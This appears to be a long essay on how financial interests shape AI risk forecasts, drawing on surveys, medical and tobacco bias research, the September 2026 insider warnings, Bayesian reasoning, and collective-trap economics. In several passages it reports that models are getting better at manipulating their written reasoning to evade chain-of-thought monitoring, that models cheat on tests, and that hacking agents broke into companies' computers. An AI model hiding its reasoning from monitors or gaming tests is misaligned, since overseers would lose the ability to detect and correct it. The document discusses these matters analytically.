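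Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms change what people say rather than what they believe. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of those who refused. The company dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Such terms make public discussion more reassuring, because they silence former employees who are critical of the company but not those who are pleased with it. An anonymous survey partly avoids this problem, if respondents trust the anonymity.

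### Believing what pays

Money can also affect sincere beliefs through motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence less critically when it supports a conclusion one wants to be true. The economist Linda Babcock and three colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment published in 1995. They gave pairs of students the same file on a real road accident, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both predicted what a judge would award, with a small payment for accuracy. The plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants' when students learned their roles before reading the file, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterwards.

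The students had a reason to predict accurately, and none of them had chosen a side, so dishonesty and selection can't easily explain the result. It suggests that people read evidence differently once they know which conclusion would help them. Company researchers and campaigners against AI usually know this before they open a paper on AI risk. Motivated reasoning can therefore push towards reassurance or alarm, depending on the person's position. Disclosure does least to fix this source of bias, because the person giving the biased forecast believes it.

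### What medicine and tobacco show

Medical researchers have measured the effects of industry money much more carefully. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, draws on 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 other studies reached a favourable overall conclusion, about 67 of 100 company-funded ones would.

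The company-funded studies looked no worse than the others on the standard checks for bias. But a company can get favorable results from carefully run trials by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce some of the difference without any bias. However, Lundh and colleagues also found that the written conclusions of company-funded studies matched their results less often, which the choice of promising drugs wouldn't explain.

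An AI expert's forecast is more like a review article than a trial, because the expert is giving an opinion on evidence that others can also read. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the research on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. This gap doesn't show how many scientists the industry persuaded, since tobacco companies could seek out those who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful.

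These fields show that commercial interests can have large effects on expert opinion, but not how large the effects are in AI. No trial can measure AI's effects over the next century, so personal interests have more room to influence forecasts. On the other hand, a drug company always wants to hear that its drug is safe, while an AI company might gain from some kinds of alarm, for example if they led to rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Unlike tobacco companies, some AI companies also recruited their first employees from people who feared the technology. The 34% figure from medicine therefore doesn't justify discounting an AI researcher's forecast by the same amount.

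### Company and university researchers compared

In the London survey, researchers at firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as we would expect if commercial interests shaped their opinions. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked for people's greatest worry, 7% of company respondents wrote about hype, compared with 4% of those in universities. Hype helps companies raise money, so their staff's greater concern about it doesn't look like a commercial bias. Slightly more company respondents also wrote about lost jobs (9%, compared with 7%), but that difference is small enough to be chance. None of the company respondents named environmental damage, compared with 2% of those in universities.

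A question about training data is a better test, because one answer would cost AI companies a great deal. Among university researchers, 47% said companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 43% of industry researchers, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that industry researchers simply adopt their industry's position. However, many of the industry researchers worked for firms that don't train large models, so the result is only weak evidence about frontier companies.

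The forecasting panel provides similar evidence. Company staff on the panel made forecasts much like those of the other experts, although staff who volunteer to take part may be unusual.

A clear gap in forecasts between experts with and without a financial stake in AI wouldn't necessarily be due to money. In all three rounds of the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America, and financial interests probably don't explain that difference.

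### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between Anthropic's employees and American adults. One co-author is Charles Jones, the economist who calculated how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify. In surveys from August 2026, the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
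|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could handle by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could take over four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

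The second and third rows cover only Americans with jobs, and the fourth only those who use AI at work.

박정환 (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* that the groups weren't surveyed in quite the same way. The public sample was 10,980 members of an online panel, weighted to match the population. The staff sample was an unweighted internal poll of 1,334 people from every department, about a quarter of the company. Only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers. Excluding them can't explain the gap on Nobel-level discoveries. Even if 21% had chosen "don't know" on that question and all of them expected such a discovery, the public's figure would rise only to about 52%.

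The growth figures need more caution because nobody in either group forecast them. The researchers calculated them by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. The public's 5.4% for 2030 is already higher than the 5% that the forecasting panel's experts expected in rich countries by 2050 under rapid progress. Most ordinary Americans don't own Anthropic shares, so the model must account for a good part of these high numbers.

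Commercial interest could explain the gap in the table, because staff have good reason to hope that AI will be very capable. Inside knowledge could also explain it, since staff use the newest models all day and can watch them improve. So could self-selection, because someone who expected little from AI would be less likely to apply to Anthropic. Sacher and colleagues favour the explanation that staff have had different experiences of AI. The reported time savings support this, but people can misjudge how much time they save. In a METR experiment with the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people's impressions of them may still be inaccurate.

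In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This counts against a crude form of bias, because employees who were shading their answers to make AI look harmless would probably have denied the link. However, the published results cover AI's capabilities and economic effects, so they don't show whether staff are more or less worried than the public about losing control of AI.

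### How to separate interest from knowledge

Companies could make some useful comparisons by better using data they already have. Anthropic's poll covered every department, so it included recruiters and finance staff as well as researchers. Both groups own shares, but the researchers know much more about the next model. If recruiters were just as confident as researchers hired at the same time, technical knowledge could hardly be the main reason for their confidence, although recruiters also hear what their colleagues think.

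Another approach would be to compare employees who do the same work but joined just before and just after a jump in the company's valuation. An engineer hired in March might, by chance, own five times as much equity as one hired in June. If the engineers with more equity were consistently less worried about risk, ownership would be the most likely explanation.

Researchers could also survey government testers who study unreleased models and own no shares in the companies. Suppose 91% of company staff, 87% of these testers and 60% of academics without early access expected AI to gain some new ability by 2030. Share ownership could then account for only about four points of the difference between staff and academics, unless the testers were hoping for company jobs. Knowledge or self-selection would have to explain the rest. Surveying the same people before and after they changed jobs would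 help to separate these two explanations, because people who already expected the ability when they applied can't have got that view from working at the company.

The other test is whether staff forecasts for the next year turn out more accurate than those of equally qualified outsiders. If they do, the staff probably know something the outsiders don't. But a good record on capabilities would still be weak evidence of how well they judge danger, as the 2022 tournament showed for experts in general.

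### Interests outside the companies

People who warn about AI have financial interests too. A safety researcher's salary often depends on donors who think the danger is serious, which pushes towards alarm. The sums are much smaller than at AI companies. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million in a call for technical safety research, roughly the average stake of one Anthropic employee at the flotation. But a $100,000 grant can matter as much to someone with no other income as $1 million does to someone who already has $10 million.

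People who sell books or rely on their public standing benefit from holding a clear position, whatever it is. A book that says everyone will die, or that the whole field is a swindle, is easier to sell than one that gives a 5% chance of disaster with wide uncertainty. Someone known as a critic of AI companies or of doomsayers would lose readers and invitations by changing sides.

The financial interests of the two sides also overlap. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Their organisations support research on the dangers of AI and paid for the AI Impacts survey. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities hope to receive billions of dollars from the flotation. If much of that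 money goes to AI safety, Anthropic's shares will fund many of the people best placed to criticise the company, giving them a reason to stress the dangers of AI in general and to be lenient towards Anthropic.

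## How to weigh warnings and reassurances from people with a stake

In September 2026, several people inside or close to the leading AI companies warned that the technology could soon kill everyone or escape human control. Critics replied that the companies were advertising, or seeking laws that would hurt their competitors. Outsiders can't see the unreleased models or know the speakers' motives, so they need another way to decide how much weight to give such statements.

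### The September warnings

The first came on 6 September, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for extreme caution in *An Alien Mind* because he expected AI systems to play a growing part in their own development. He was especially worried about monitoring. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour largely by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. Pachocki reported that this check was becoming less reliable because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing out their reasoning. He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

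Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said senior staff tone down their language for the press and admit their fear in private. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he didn't accuse either company of faking it. His post had over 150 million views within two days.

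Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% in a public reply agreeing with Coxon. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that employees are generally more concerned the more senior they are.

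On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the risk rises to about 6% in each of the second and third years. In November he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That forecast is about what AI could do, so it doesn't contradict his 4% estimate for loss of control.

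In a video for Palisade Research, Google DeepMind research scientist Neel Nanda put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Palisade, a nonprofit, collected testimony from current and former staff, according to a 29 September Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A project like this attracts worried employees, so the videos can't show how common the worry is.

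Coxon gave outsiders very little to check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of negligence and no project that anyone could shut down. Pachocki was more specific, and other researchers can test whether a chain of thought still reveals what a model is doing. Coxon's and Hubinger's statements are mostly testimony, so their value depends on the speakers' motives.

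### Three explanations

Insiders who warn about AI may simply believe what they say. If so, they should say the same things in private, some should have said them before much money was involved, and a few should give up money over them. There is some evidence for all three. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. Christiano was publishing high risk estimates in 2023. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of recklessness too, which is unlikely to raise their price.

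The second explanation is publicity. Saying that a product could end the world also implies that it is extremely powerful, and Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood the public with talk of future risks, whereas cigarette makers agreed in 1953 to answer bad news by asking for more research. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender thinks such talk draws attention away from the environmental damage and exploited labour behind AI.

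At least one company document has made a model sound scarier than it was. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the prompts and other help people had given the model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026). Because OpenAI published the report voluntarily, it could choose how to tell the story.

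If the September warnings were publicity too, they should have come at a useful time and flattered the product. The timing fits, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Hubinger's remark that today's models carry little risk also fits, because it reassures customers. But a marketing department is very unlikely to have approved the admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, or to have asked staff to endorse a man who had just called the company irresponsible. Some people had been urging Anthropic to run a cheerful campaign instead. Amodei rejected the idea in August, in comments reproduced by Willison (2026), because, he said, most people now find promises about curing cancer deceptive. Those people would probably not have suggested such a campaign if they thought fear was already selling the product. The publicity explanation works better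 for official reports and executives' speeches than for researchers' posts.

The third explanation is that companies want rules that hurt their competitors. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode argues that executives scare lawmakers into passing laws that the companies can help write and that burden smaller and foreign rivals. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had described the legislation Amodei outlined in November as regulatory capture.

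On this theory, warnings should come with proposals that the leading companies can easily accept. But Coxon mentioned a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Hajdari in *'A gamble with our lives'*. That ban would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most. It would also preserve their lead, but investors were paying for growth.

Pachocki's essay fits the theory better. He wants voluntary safety policies like OpenAI's to become compulsory minimum standards that outside auditors or governments enforce. OpenAI already employs people to carry out such policies, while a new competitor would have to hire its own. Two readers of a blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport disagreed about how much that would matter. One thought entering the AI industry was already so expensive that rules would add little, while the other said a start-up can buy chips anywhere but would struggle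 to find compliance specialists.

A scientist who was sincerely afraid might propose the same standards as one acting out of self-interest, so readers can't tell his motive from the proposal alone. A company would give better evidence of sincere concern by supporting rules that burden it more than its rivals, such as limits that apply only to the most capable models.

People can also be sincere and wrong. Nathan Lambert, who supports openly downloadable models, thinks Coxon acted in good faith, although Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers* that staff at the leading companies work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgment. The same doubt applies to Marks's observation about senior staff. They may be more worried because they see more, or because Anthropic's earliest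 recruits came from the AI safety community and have since been promoted.

### How far a warning should move an estimate

Bayes' rule can show how much these doubts matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger from AI is high. She also thinks insiders would warn the public 60% of the time if the danger were high and 20% of the time if it were low.

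Of 100 possible situations, 20 have high danger, and insiders warn in 12 of those. The other 80 have low danger, and insiders warn in 16 of those. Insiders therefore warn in 28 situations, 12 of which have high danger, so someone who hears a warning should raise their estimate of the probability of high danger from 20% to 43%.

A more cynical reader thinks insiders would warn half the time even if the danger were low, because warnings bring publicity or because anxious people take these jobs. He would expect warnings in 40 low-danger situations as well as 12 dangerous ones, so a warning should raise his estimate of the chance of high danger only from 20% to 23%.

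If high danger means a 20% chance of catastrophe and low danger means a 1% chance, both readers start with an overall risk of 4.8%. The warning raises her estimate to 9.1% and his to 5.4%. Neither ends up near certainty, but neither should ignore the warning completely. It would carry no information only if insiders were equally likely to give it whether the danger was high or low.

Silence from insiders is also evidence. If none had warned, the first reader should have lowered her 20% to 11%, and the cynic should have lowered his to 17%. Someone who thinks the warnings mean nothing can't consistently be reassured when they stop. Exit agreements like OpenAI's old one also make silence hard to interpret. Christiano had signed it but never mentioned this publicly until a reader asked him.

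Several warnings are harder to weigh than one because they may not be independent. Three independent warnings, each three times as likely if the danger is high as if it is low, would raise the first reader's estimate from 20% to 87%. But Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon, and all three had worked at the same company, where they presumably heard many of the same arguments. Together, their posts count for more than one warning but far less than three. Nanda, who works for a competitor, is a little more independent, though safety researchers at different companies read one another's work.

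The right false-alarm rate also varies from person to person. Alignment research attracts people who already fear AI, so Hubinger might well have issued a warning even in a fairly safe world, and the cynic's 50% may be about right for him. As OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki directs research that makes its models more capable, so he has less reason to announce that nobody is ready for the results. His warning probably deserves more weight than Hubinger's, even though he gave no probability.

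A change in an expert's opinion can be more informative than a view they were already known to hold. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%, so his worry now is unsurprising. His view that so much of the danger falls in the next three years is newer. Some readers of his statement thought he had softened its tone because he was becoming a director. If they are right, his new position gave him a reason to be reassuring, and his numbers are more credible because he gave them despite that pressure.

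### The same test for reassurance

Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, dismissed extinction predictions as unscientific in September 2026, and his statement should be weighed the same way. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate that the danger is high, and that Huang would dismiss the danger 95% of the time if it were low and 90% of the time if it were high. Out of 100 situations, he would dismiss it in 76 of the 80 with low danger and 18 of the 20 with high danger. The danger is high in 18 of those 94 dismissals, so the reader should lower the estimate to about 19%.

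A salesman's confidence is weak evidence because we would expect him to express it whether or not it was justified, so his case depends on the reasons he gives. His point about the lack of data is as good as it would be from anyone else.

Yann LeCun co-founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he benefits when people believe today's models are a dead end, but new restrictions on all advanced AI could hurt him. In Seoul in October 2026, he said fears of AI dominating humanity were science fiction, a view that suits his business. He also defended the fine-tuning of language models in the same speech, even though this makes his rivals' products sound better. That defence deserves a bit more trust because he had less to gain from it.

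Pachocki also gave a reassurance in his essay of 6 September, writing that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just begun to release, was "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was selling Astra, so outside tests are worth more than his opinion. Gray Swan later found that an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated less often than the models from other companies in its comparison. But Pachocki's own warning makes this less reassuring. If models are getting better at manipulating the reasoning that testers read, a model could score well partly because it hides its faults better.

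Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed more broadly that more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions more closely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, adds that the consequences can be worse when such models go wrong. If each new model had half as many serious failures but each failure did four times as much damage, the expected harm would double even though every safety test showed an improvement.

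### "Then why are you racing to build it?"

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presents this question as the obvious response to a company that calls its future products dangerous. Newport asks it angrily in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* and proposes stopping as the answer.

Newport thinks the alarm is really about one narrow kind of AI agent. An agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Newport is not very worried about the agents that help programmers write code. The ones that broke into other companies' computers in the summer had hacking tools, models with their safeguards removed, few limits on their actions, and permission to run for days without supervision. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could give up such agents today with "essentially zero impact" on projected revenue.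 Since they don't, he suspects that leaders like Altman and Amodei see superintelligence as a kind of salvation. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport also tells the companies to stop posing as reluctant stewards of something inevitable.

Newport is right that companies choose what to build, and banning that particular set-up would be sensible. But a ban wouldn't address Hubinger and Christiano's fear of a superintelligence that emerges when AI takes over AI research. Automating that research requires agents that work for long periods with little help, and the companies already depend on such agents. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of their own. The companies would lose much more by giving up these agents than Newport suggests.

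Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. If he's right, Hubinger is mistaken about the danger, but not necessarily hypocritical. A person can consistently fear a technology and work on it. Marks says he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. Coxon, whose work made the models more capable, didn't have the same defence.

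AI companies usually defend building advanced AI by saying that somebody else would build it anyway. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Marks gives the same reason, along with commercial incentives, for why developers carry on, and he signed the employees' open letter asking for ways to slow down.

Every company can use this defence, but they can't all be the most responsible. People at a company that needs a reason to continue can also easily grow more afraid of rivals. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

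A company that really is more careful than its rivals might still do more harm than good by joining the race to build superintelligence. Suppose three equally fast companies are competing. The careful one has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and the other two have a 15% chance each. The overall risk is about 13%, and it rises to 15% if the careful company drops out. But if the careful company's presence makes everyone hurry, adding two percentage points to each company's risk, the total with all three is just over 15%, so staying makes things slightly worse. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and companies that justify taking part by saying they are more careful have an obvious reason to assume it is small.

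Developers can also slow down without stopping completely. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down. Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination, but that each developer can do a lot alone, including slowing its own work and publishing evidence about the dangers.

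Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, but it isn't entirely, because if attackers have a model that can break into almost any network, a hospital needs something comparable to find its security holes first. Pachocki also warns against using the argument as an excuse for recklessness. At most, it justifies keeping up with the most dangerous rival, so a company already ahead would need another reason to speed up.

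## How demand for AI makes restraint costly

People and businesses keep paying for better AI, so a company that deliberately slows, pauses or withholds more capable AI may lose customers to a rival. Such restraint can therefore cost a company money even when its leaders think it wise.

### From a subscription to the next model

More than a billion people use AI, and over 900 million use ChatGPT in a typical week. Most pay nothing. The paying customers are individual subscribers and businesses that buy AI for their staff or build it into their products. In autumn 2025, Anthropic said businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue, while the Financial Times reported that consumers supplied about 70% of OpenAI's. These shares may have changed since.

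Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing of 2 November. That covered about 97% of its operating costs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its revenue covered less than half of its costs. Investors make up the difference because they expect much larger sales later, and a huge audience of free users helps persuade them that revenue will follow.

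Expected revenue matters even more for computing power, because companies must reserve chips and data centres long before they use them. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter pace, it would need 13 years to earn that much, so the commitments only make sense if sales keep growing fast.

AI companies use the same chips to serve existing customers and to train and test the next model. Better algorithms have also contributed a great deal to progress, but researchers need chips for the experiments that produce them. The new model attracts more customers, whose money helps fund the one after it.

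Long contracts for computing also make it harder for a company to pause development. Suppose a company has $60 billion in annual revenue and has agreed to pay $50 billion a year for computing. If it pauses work on its next model and a fifth of its customers move to a rival with a newer one, its revenue falls to $48 billion, less than its computing bill alone. The loss might be smaller, since the company could use the chips freed by the pause to serve customers, or rent them out. But without the contracts, it could have cut its costs as its revenue fell.

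### A tiny share of a large risk

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Imagine a town of 1,000 people where an AI subscription is worth $300 a year more to its buyer than she pays for it. Each subscription also adds to a risk that the whole town shares, which does $500 of harm, or 50 cents per person. A buyer therefore gains $299.50 from her own subscription. If everyone buys one, each person gains $300 but bears $500 of harm from the town's 1,000 subscriptions, and ends up $200 worse off than if nobody had bought one. Even then, anyone who cancels alone loses another $299.50, because she gives up $300 and avoids only 50 cents of harm.

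The result depends on the size of the harm. If each subscription did $200 of harm instead of $500, everyone would end up $100 better off. An optimist might argue that subscriptions also help pay for models that find cures. If that made their overall effect on others positive, people would be buying too little AI. The example can't settle whether AI is dangerous, but it shows that people's willingness to buy AI isn't evidence that it's safe.

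When the harm is spread across the whole world instead of the town, the buyer bears almost none of it herself. Suppose a pessimist thinks a year of AI development adds one percentage point to the risk of everyone dying, and divides the blame among customers in proportion to their spending. A $240 subscription out of $120 billion in sales accounts for two billionths of the added risk. It raises the buyer's own chance of dying by one in fifty billion, which is worth a fiftieth of a cent to her if she values her life at $10 million. Across eight billion people, the same subscription causes an average of 0.16 deaths. These numbers are invented, and dividing the blame this way is crude, since no company changes its plans over one customer. But cancelling would give even someone terrified of AI almost no protection.

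Businesses are less free than individuals to avoid using AI. If AI lets one law firm draft a contract for $600 instead of $1,000, a competitor that refuses to use it will lose clients. Once both firms use it, competition may push the price down until the clients get most of the benefit. Neither firm is then much better off than before, but either would lose clients if it stopped using AI.

### Worried customers

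*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Meanwhile, people kept buying AI services, and Anthropic's revenue in the quarter ending 30 September was about 47% higher than in the previous quarter. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily.

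The poll and revenue figures describe partly different people. A poll counts every adult equally, but revenue depends on how much each customer spends, so a few thousand companies can push it up even if most adults use AI no more than before. Employees also may not have chosen the AI systems their firms buy. OpenAI, which has relied more on consumers, had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal.

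Still, many people both use AI and worry about it. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests, but is deeply concerned about its effects on children and wants the government to regulate it. The rules she wants would apply to everyone, including her, so she isn't being hypocritical. If she alone stopped using AI, she would lose time without slowing any company down.

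People give up nothing by answering a poll, though, and some of the 64% might change their minds if a slowdown required a sacrifice. A better test is to have people choose with money at stake.

### Paying for everyone to quit

In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran such a test for social media with more than 1,000 American college students (*Product market traps in social media*, 2026). They asked each student for the smallest payment she would accept to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student would get it only if it met her price. Naming too high a price could only make her miss an offer she would have liked, so honesty was the best strategy.

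Students first said how much they would need to be paid to quit the platform if everyone else kept using it. They then said how much they would need if the researchers also asked all the other participants at their university to quit for money. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate their accounts.

| Users' average answers, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
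|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other participants were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for all participants to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users willing to pay for all to quit | 60% | 46% |

By these figures, TikTok's presence on campus makes the average user $24 worse off. Being the only one without it would make her $79 worse off, the $24 plus the $55 she would have to be paid to quit alone. She therefore uses TikTok to limit her losses. A company that looked only at the $55 would conclude that she was satisfied. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Students who wished a platform didn't exist but still used it most often gave fear of missing out as the reason.

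Dislike of technology in general doesn't explain the result, because students still put a positive value on navigation apps when everyone would have to give them up. The exact amounts are less certain. Asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60% would pay to remove it from campus. For Instagram, the share who said they would prefer a world without it was higher than the share who would pay to remove it. The sample was also selective. According to the fuller account in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance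 of that at about 45%.

Students in this experiment suffer from being left out, so they can protect themselves by joining. But a catastrophe caused by AI would harm users and non-users alike, so using AI would protect nobody. People can still be trapped, as in the town with 1,000 subscriptions, but not by fear of missing out. That fear matters more at school and work, where a person without AI may fall behind.

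### Parents and AI subscriptions

Three of the four economists ran a similar study of AI with two other colleagues. For *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues recruited about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Parents said how much they would pay for their child to have a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. On average, they would pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60%, if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if 20% did.

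In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, some also read that high school students who had used AI freely did nearly 20% worse on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without it. On average, these parents went from thinking AI helps such skills to thinking it harms them. They were willing to pay just as much for the subscription as the other parents. But 57% of them said they would prefer a world where no students could use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had read only about its benefits.

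The study's results fit a collective trap well, and they suggest that warning people about a danger may increase support for a ban without reducing sales. In follow-up experiments, parents didn't rate AI's quality any higher when more teenagers used it, so they weren't simply treating its popularity as a sign of quality. But fear that their child would fall behind was not parents' only motive. Of those who supported a ban and still let their children use AI, 20% mentioned it, according to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*. More than 70% of parents said AI would help their child in the short run.

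Parents also didn't have to pay anything for the ban, whereas the students had put a price on everyone quitting. The harm was weaker reasoning in their own children, which a parent can at least partly prevent by refusing to buy. An individual can't reduce a shared risk of catastrophe that way, so the study doesn't show how much AI users would pay for the whole industry to slow down.

### Wanting this model but not the next

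Many people may see no conflict between using AI and wanting it to develop more slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, while 21% preferred the ban. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, which would still have let people keep the AI products they already had.

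In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no drawbacks, and the respondents came from an opt-in online panel. The polls also differ by age, with people under 30 more concerned than people over 60 in the September AP-NORC poll, but the youngest voters least concerned in June. Even so, support for limits on development was far higher in all three polls than one would expect from sales.

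People have the same mixed feelings about other products. In a 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that 91% of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Few people would call these owners hypocrites for having the phone. The question was hypothetical, however, and owners may have been thinking mainly of the cost of upgrading.

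With AI, though, people whose wishes are consistent can still make purchases that work against them. Someone who likes the current model and wants the next one delayed can't support only the current one, because the company spends her money on building the next and uses its growth to persuade investors to fund it. The "no conflict" explanation fits her wishes, but the collective trap prevents her from fulfilling them through what she buys.

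### Why more rivals can mean less caution

Competition may trap companies too. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill, then chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's level of caution is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

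Races also differ in how much the teams mind losing, which is called enmity in the model. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while at 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

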